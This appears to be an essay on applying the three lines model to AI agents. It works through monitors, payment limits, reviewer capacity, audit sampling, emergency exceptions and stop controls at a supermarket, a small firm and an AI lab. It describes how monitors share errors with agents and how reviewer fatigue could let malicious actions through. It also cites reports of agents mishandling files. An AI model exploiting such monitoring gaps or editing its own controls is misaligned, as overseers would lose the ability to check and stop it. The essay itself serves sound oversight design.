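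The most accurate judges were even more prone to shared errors, including when they came from different suppliers. Buying the monitor from another company may therefore protect less than it appears to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges did not meaningfully outperform the best judge alone. Judging answers is different from watching an agent's actions, so the figures may not apply to monitors, but similar training could cause shared errors in both.

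*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system made of AI agents, warns that shared errors can turn an apparently varied set of methods into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several underlying models and combining them with software that always gives the same result for the same input. A £50 limit in the phone company's billing code is useful for this reason. It doesn't test whether a credit is deserved, but it keeps the credit to £50 even if a persuasive false complaint misleads both the agent and the monitor.

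The second line can measure how often the agent and its monitor make the same errors by testing both on cases with known answers. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 20 out of 200 bad requests and the monitor misses 10% of bad requests overall. If the monitor's errors were independent of the agent's, it would miss about two of those 20. If it misses 12, the two share many of their errors, and the company should not treat the monitor as an independent check.

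### Does the three lines model suit agents?

Serine would keep the three lines model but build each line into the work itself. Her main addition for auditors is to test "controls in motion" by tracing real cases from the agent's input to its action, instead of relying on approval records and committee minutes. They would also check whether escalation worked under time pressure and whether staff could explain the result without help from several engineers.

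Bain puts more weight on technology. It argues that policy documents and committees cannot keep up with hundreds of agents, so companies should write their rules into the shared platform the agents run on. The platform would give each agent its own identity, time-limited permissions, and firm caps on spending and running time. Arthur's *First-Line Governance* (2026) similarly argues that the teams that build agents increasingly want controls before launch, but that each team may build its own and leave the company without common standards or a complete view.

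These proposals are more compatible than they appear, because both Bain and Arthur keep the three lines. A platform enforces rules, while the lines determine who makes them. A platform would help most with limits that nobody enforces and exceptions that never expire. It can't determine whether a credit was deserved or give a risk officer more standing.

A shared platform also creates a new risk, because one mistake in it can affect every agent. At Citigroup, one software bug disabled several checks at once. If compliance and audit see only what the platform records, they may be unable to monitor the agents just when the controls fail. The platform therefore needs an owner independent of the teams that want to launch agents, and auditors need a way to check its records against the systems the agents changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such a platform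 is only an internal control unless outsiders also have access to it.

Richard Anderson, a company chair and risk specialist, makes a more basic objection in *Why the Three Lines Model Solves the Wrong Problem*, an essay that is not about AI agents. He argues that most modern failures happen because organisations misunderstand what is going on, not because responsibilities are unclear. Each line can do its job well while warnings become softer on their way to the board. He would keep the model but add ways to bring different views together while people are still uncertain.

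This argument fits HBOS fairly well, because the bank's directors heard that the loans were sound, but it does not fit Credit Suisse, where staff could see that Archegos was far over its limits. Anderson himself writes that known risks go unaddressed because no line feels "authorised to convert unease into intervention". A better division of duties could help to solve this problem of authority.

Several of these writers have a commercial interest. Bain sells advice to reorganising companies. Arthur sells a control platform, and its article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Serine and Anderson co-founded KLA Digital and RiskMetrica, which may benefit if companies follow their advice. None of them offers a study comparing companies that use different approaches.

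Three of their disagreements would change what a company does:

- **Can the second line stop a launch?** Bain wants legal, risk and compliance staff to solve problems early instead of acting as vetoes. The PRA wants risk functions to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading. A company can involve risk staff from the beginning and still let them stop the launch.
- **Should a person approve individual actions?** Serine wants companies to define the points at which human judgement is mandatory. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* calls human reviewers of very fast systems a "rubber stamp" that creates a false sense of security. Bain would have a person confirm only high-stakes or irreversible actions, which fits Serine's approach and avoids much of ASIS's objection, provided there are few enough of them.
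- **Do the lines have to be separate departments?** ICAEW says boards should treat the lines as activities, and that how people are organised matters less than whether they understand their roles and can carry them out. Financial regulators want a sharper separation. ICAEW's view suits a small company that can't afford three departments. But a better understanding of their roles would not have made the risk staff inside HBOS's divisions independent.

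## A worked example: dividing the controls on a payments agent

A company can settle these disagreements one control at a time. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. All the figures for this company are illustrative. The agent handles 4,000 invoices a day, worth £6 million in total. It reads each invoice, compares it with the order, checks that the goods arrived, schedules the payment and updates the accounts, which adds up to 20,000 actions a day.

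The agent pays invoices of up to £10,000 on its own. For invoices between £10,000 and £50,000, it prepares the payment and a person approves it. Staff pay anything larger without the agent. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at Dayos, a software company whose agent handles requests for IT support. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to act on the next 30%, and does not handle the rest.

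IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. If people at the supermarket spent ten minutes approving each of its 4,000 daily payments, the work would take 667 hours a day. The supermarket therefore holds each small payment for an hour before the money leaves, so that it can still be reversed.

### Who does what

The head of payments runs the team that pays suppliers, so she is in the first line. The risk officer is in the second line and reports to the chief risk officer. A platform team runs the software.

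| Control | Owner | Operator | Who can object, and with what power | What audit tests | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Head of payments | Platform team | Risk officer can block a new permission | Whether the agent's login can do anything forbidden | Objection within two working days; removal within an hour |
| Payment limits: £50,000 each, £1 million an hour, £8 million a day | Head of payments | Platform team | Risk officer can lower a limit alone and must agree to any increase | Whether a test copy refuses payments above each limit | Software refuses at once; risk officer answers requests within two working days |
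| Approval above £10,000 | Head of payments | Reviewers in the payments team | Risk officer can lower the threshold alone and must agree to any increase | Whether an outsider decides the same cases the same way | Decision by the end of the next working day |
| Monitoring | Head of payments | Platform team runs the monitor; reviewers answer alerts | Risk officer can block any change that would reduce alerts | Whether planted faulty invoices raise an alert | Software holds the payment at once; reviewers answer by the end of the next working day |
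| Exceptions | Chief risk officer | Platform team | Head of payments can appeal to the chief executive | Whether each changed setting had an approval and expired on time | Answer within 30 minutes in an emergency |
| Stopping and restarting | Head of payments | On-call platform engineer | Nobody can delay a stop; risk officer can refuse a restart | How long an unannounced stop takes | Five minutes to stop; no deadline for restarting |
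| Logs | Head of security | Security team | Risk officer can require more detail | Whether the log matches the bank statements | Entry before the money leaves |
| Vendor model changes | Head of payments | Platform team | Risk officer can block a new version | Whether every version in use passed its tests | 30 days' notice from the vendor; objection within ten working days |

### Reasons for the contestable choices

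The supermarket lets either the risk officer or the head of payments tighten a payment limit alone, but requires both to agree before loosening one. If the head of payments thinks the risk officer has set a limit too low, they can appeal to the chief executive, but the lower limit applies in the meantime. Making the risk officer the sole owner of the limits would also make it harder for the business to loosen them. But nobody outside the risk function would then challenge its figures, and the head of payments could treat any loss below the limit as someone else's mistake.

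The chief risk officer owns the procedure for exceptions because the payments team, which requests most of them, should not also write the rules for judging those requests.

The agent's permissions let it see only a reference number for each supplier, not the supplier's bank details. Separate software fills in the account, so a false invoice with new bank details cannot redirect a payment. IMDA describes a stricter version at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, whose payroll agent never receives salaries or account numbers.

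Terminal 3 also has its human resources director declare a ceiling before each monthly payroll, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The supermarket could similarly base each day's limit on the invoices due, but a fixed £8 million limit is safer, though cruder, because false invoices can't raise it.

Some large financial firms would put the reviewers in a separate control office between the first and second lines. FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, warns that such an office can dilute responsibility. The supermarket keeps its reviewers in the payments team. These reviewers have a reason to clear alerts quickly, so the risk officer reopens ten randomly chosen closed cases a day. The FCA found some trading firms making similar checks on closed alerts about market abuse.

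The security team keeps the logs so that the platform team cannot erase evidence of its own mistakes. The platform team can add entries but cannot delete them. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, likewise separates the staff who administer access from those who administer audit functions.

The payments team's duty manager, the risk officer, the head of security and the on-call engineer can each stop the agent without asking anyone. An unnecessary stop does little harm, since most invoices can wait a few hours. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in *General organisational requirements*, require that compliance staff either have access to the kill switch or can always reach someone who does.

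When the vendor changes the agent, the head of payments decides whether the new version still suits the job, and the risk officer can block it. IMDA suggests a full review for a new model and a lighter one for a small edit to the agent's instructions. The FCA found that firms using outside suppliers' trading algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. The supermarket runs its own tests on the new version, using 3,000 old invoices for which the supermarket knows the right answers. If the vendor withdraws the old version before the tests are finished, the agent stops and staff pay the urgent invoices.

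### How much work the reviewers can do

If the software flags 0.5% of the agent's actions, reviewers receive 100 cases a day. In this example, 40 are payments above £10,000 and 60 are actions that the monitor flags as unusual. At ten minutes each, the cases take about 17 hours to review. A reviewer can probably concentrate for six hours a day, so the supermarket needs three.

Three reviewers can handle 108 cases a day, only eight more than the 100 that need review. If one is ill, the other two can handle 72, and 28 cases wait until the next day. The software should keep those payments on hold, because otherwise the two reviewers would have to get through all 100 at about seven minutes each.

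If the supermarket grows and the agent takes 200,000 actions a day, the monitor will flag 1,000 cases a day, which will take 167 hours to review. The company will then need 28 reviewers. If it keeps three, they will have about a minute for each case. It could instead flag only 0.05% of actions, but the monitor would miss more errors. The head of payments should have to choose between these options before the volume rises, and the risk officer should have to agree.

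*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource and compares a system that sends a person five cases a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and likely to approve a malicious one. A fraudster could exploit this by sending hundreds of odd but harmless invoices before the false one, so the monitor should also raise an alarm when the number of cases suddenly rises.

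Reid and colleagues add that reviewing can decline in this way, unnoticed, long before an error gets through. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A low rate of overruling could mean that reviewers are missing errors or that the agent is usually right, so the supermarket plants two faulty invoices a day among the real cases, about 40 a month, and counts how many the reviewers catch.

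*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review is meaningful only if the reviewer can see independently what the agent is doing. IMDA wants approval requests to be short, without long logs. The supermarket can meet both requirements by showing the amount, the supplier and the reason for the alert first, with the original invoice, order and delivery note attached. The agent's own explanation should come last.

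Even careful reviewers will disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, people judged the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Invoices are probably easier to judge, because reviewers can compare them with an order. The company should still write down its definition of an error before its auditors start counting errors.

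### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong. As with the bank's test conversations, an auditor needs a random sample of about 3,000 actions to be 95% sure of seeing at least one error. (The chance that *n* actions contain no errors is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 2,995.) Checking them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or about four months' work for one auditor.

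If the auditor recognises only 80% of the errors she sees, she needs to sample about 3,750 actions. She would need a new sample if the model were replaced halfway through the year.

She should draw her sample from all the agent's actions, including those the monitor did not flag. At one error per 1,000 actions, the agent makes 20 errors a day. If the monitor flags 15 of them, the other five are among 19,900 unflagged actions, or about one in 4,000. To be 95% sure of finding at least one such error, she would have to check about 12,000 unflagged actions, which would take about 2,000 hours. If the monitor missed fewer errors, she would have to check even more actions to find one.

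Sampling is therefore best for errors that need judgement, such as paying for goods that arrived damaged. FMSB points out that internal auditors now have enough computing power to analyse all of a firm's activity. For simpler errors, the supermarket's auditors can compare every payment, about a million a year, with the supplier records and the limits. This would find each duplicate payment and each payment to the wrong account, if the supplier records are correct.

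### A request on a Friday evening

On Wednesday the machine that scans paper invoices breaks down. By Friday, £11 million of invoices are due, but the agent can pay only £8 million. At 17:40 the payments team asks for a daily limit of £12 million until the backlog is gone. The software sends the request to the on-call risk officer, who is ill and does not answer. After 30 minutes it forwards the request to the chief risk officer, who is on a plane.

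At 18:40 the decision passes to a duty executive from outside the finance department, named in advance by the company and this week the head of legal. She cannot raise the daily limit, but she can approve up to £2 million of extra payments, for named invoices only, until midnight. The chief risk officer agreed to these terms months earlier, without time pressure. If the duty executive did not answer either, the limit would stay the same. IMDA similarly recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable.

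She phones the head of payments on a number from the staff directory, because a fraudster might send an urgent request like this on a Friday evening. She learns that £1.4 million of the unpaid £3 million is for fresh-food suppliers who may stop their weekend deliveries. She approves those suppliers' 310 invoices, none above £10,000, and refuses the rest. The hourly limit and the one-hour hold still apply, so the last payment leaves soon after nine.

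The exception ends automatically at midnight. The US catalogue sets the same rule for emergency accounts, which, in STIG Viewer's text, a system should remove after a set period rather than at an administrator's convenience. The US government's security baseline for cloud services allows up to 96 hours from last use, according to Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)*. An account used every day would never expire under that rule, so the supermarket counts from the approval.

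The remaining £1.6 million waits until Monday, and the company may owe some interest. The duty executive cannot grant a second exception for the same backlog.

The European Commission's rules for trading firms are stricter. If a firm's controls block an order, the firm may submit it only in exceptional circumstances, on a temporary basis and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify the submission, and a named person must authorise it. At the supermarket, the risk function has agreed to the terms of the exception but has not checked the 310 invoices. That is acceptable for small payments to known suppliers, but would not be for a new supplier or a £50,000 invoice.

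On Monday morning the chief risk officer checks the payments against the list and records whether he would have agreed. He also has to explain why nobody in his department answered. The risk officer could not help being ill, but the department should have had a second person on call.

The board's risk committee sees the exception in its next quarterly report. The entry gives the £12 million request, the £1.4 million approved, the name of the duty executive, the time the exception ended and the chief risk officer's opinion. The report also counts the quarter's exceptions and shows how many were approved without the risk function. After four backlogs in one quarter, the directors should ask whether £8 million is the right limit or whether the company needs a new scanner. Internal audit separately compares the report with every limit change in the log to check that no exception has been left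 out.

### Restarting after a stop

Suppose that on another day the agent starts paying some invoices twice at 10:00, and a duty manager stops it at 11:30. The software cancels every payment still on hold, but those the agent scheduled before 10:30 have already gone out. At the agent's normal pace, these total about £300,000. The hourly limit would keep the total below £1 million even if the agent were working much faster.

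At the supermarket, the duty manager can stop the agent without anyone's approval but cannot restart it. The head of payments has to request the restart, and the risk officer has to agree. Before the restart, they need to know what caused the problem, and the agent has to process the same invoices correctly in a test copy. European trading rules similarly require certain automatic shutdowns to last until a designated member of staff switches the system back on.

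The agent then restarts with a limit of £25,000 an hour. At an average of £1,500 each, that is about 17 payments, which three reviewers can check in full. If they find no errors in two hours, the normal limits return.

The supermarket has no emergency route for restarting the agent. If the risk officer and the chief risk officer are both away, the agent stays off and staff pay the urgent invoices themselves. The supermarket treats a restart more strictly than the Friday request because it already knows that something is wrong with the agent.

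The supermarket's board must itself decide how much the company is willing to lose through the agent. The head of payments can delegate the reviewing but is still accountable for the result.

### A small firm without auditors

A furniture maker with 30 staff might use the same kind of agent to pay 40 invoices a day. That is 200 actions, so 0.5% of them is one case, which takes ten minutes. The firm has plenty of time for review but few people who are independent of one another.

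The managing director owns the controls and the bookkeeper reviews the flagged cases. A second director, who does not manage the bookkeeper, reads the bank statement every week and can stop the agent. The firm also sets a daily limit at its bank, which only the two directors together can raise. The limit still applies if the agent's software fails. The firm allows no emergency exceptions because the directors can approve an urgent payment at the bank themselves.

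The firm's outside accountant takes the place of internal audit twice a year. European trading rules make similar allowances for small firms. They require internal audit to examine a firm's yearly validation report only if the firm has an internal audit function, and under *Resilience of Trading Systems* a third party may do the independent monitoring. The FCA found that outside auditors' reviews of trading firms' self-assessments often led to improvements.

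The accountant cannot spend 500 hours on a sample. If she checks 60 of the 10,000 payments made in a year, she has a 95% chance of finding an error only if about 5% of the year's payments are wrong. It would be better to compare all 10,000 with the supplier list in a spreadsheet and look for duplicates, unfamiliar accounts and sudden jumps in price.

The directors must decide for themselves how much the firm can afford to lose, even if the vendor suggests a figure. The second director also cannot leave the bookkeeper to check the bank statement, because then nobody would check the bookkeeper's work.

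### A lab whose agents change its own code

At an AI lab, agents mostly change code. These changes have no value in pounds, so the lab can sort them by what they affect instead. An agent might change documentation without approval but need an engineer's approval to change a product. It could suggest changes to the code for training new models, the monitoring system or its own permissions, but a person would have to make them. Dayos similarly keeps its agent away from security changes and permissions.

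The head of each research team owns the permissions of the agents it uses, while the head of security owns the monitor and the logs. A safety researcher who reports to the chief risk officer and did not build these controls can block a new permission or pause an agent. For audits, the lab needs someone who reports to the board and can borrow engineers from other teams. A careful review of a code change might take an hour, so a sample of 3,000 would take 3,000 hours. The auditors would learn more per hour by planting faulty changes and seeing which get through.

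Individual engineers should not be able to switch off approvals for important code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

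The lab can reduce the number of approval requests without giving up control. Singapore's GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, let its developers run coding agents in sandboxes, where the agents could carry out some commands without asking. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and its permission to edit files lasts only one session. Tencent also lets users choose looser settings for low-risk projects, which is reasonable for a prototype but not for training code.

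A Friday request may be harder to refuse at a lab. Suppose a training run fails at 18:00, and the researchers want an agent to repair the code and restart the run over the weekend. If the lab has 1,000 chips that each cost £2 an hour, leaving them idle until 06:00 on Monday costs £120,000. The duty executive could let an engineer repair the code, but should not give the agent a permission that no independent reviewer has examined. Paying a second risk officer to be on call would cost the lab much less than one idle weekend.

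The lab's leaders cannot delegate the decision to let agents change training code or the controls on agents. Another AI system can look for faults in a proposed change, but a person with the authority to reject the change must approve it. People must also keep the power to stop an agent, and the stop mechanism should run on systems that the agent cannot edit.
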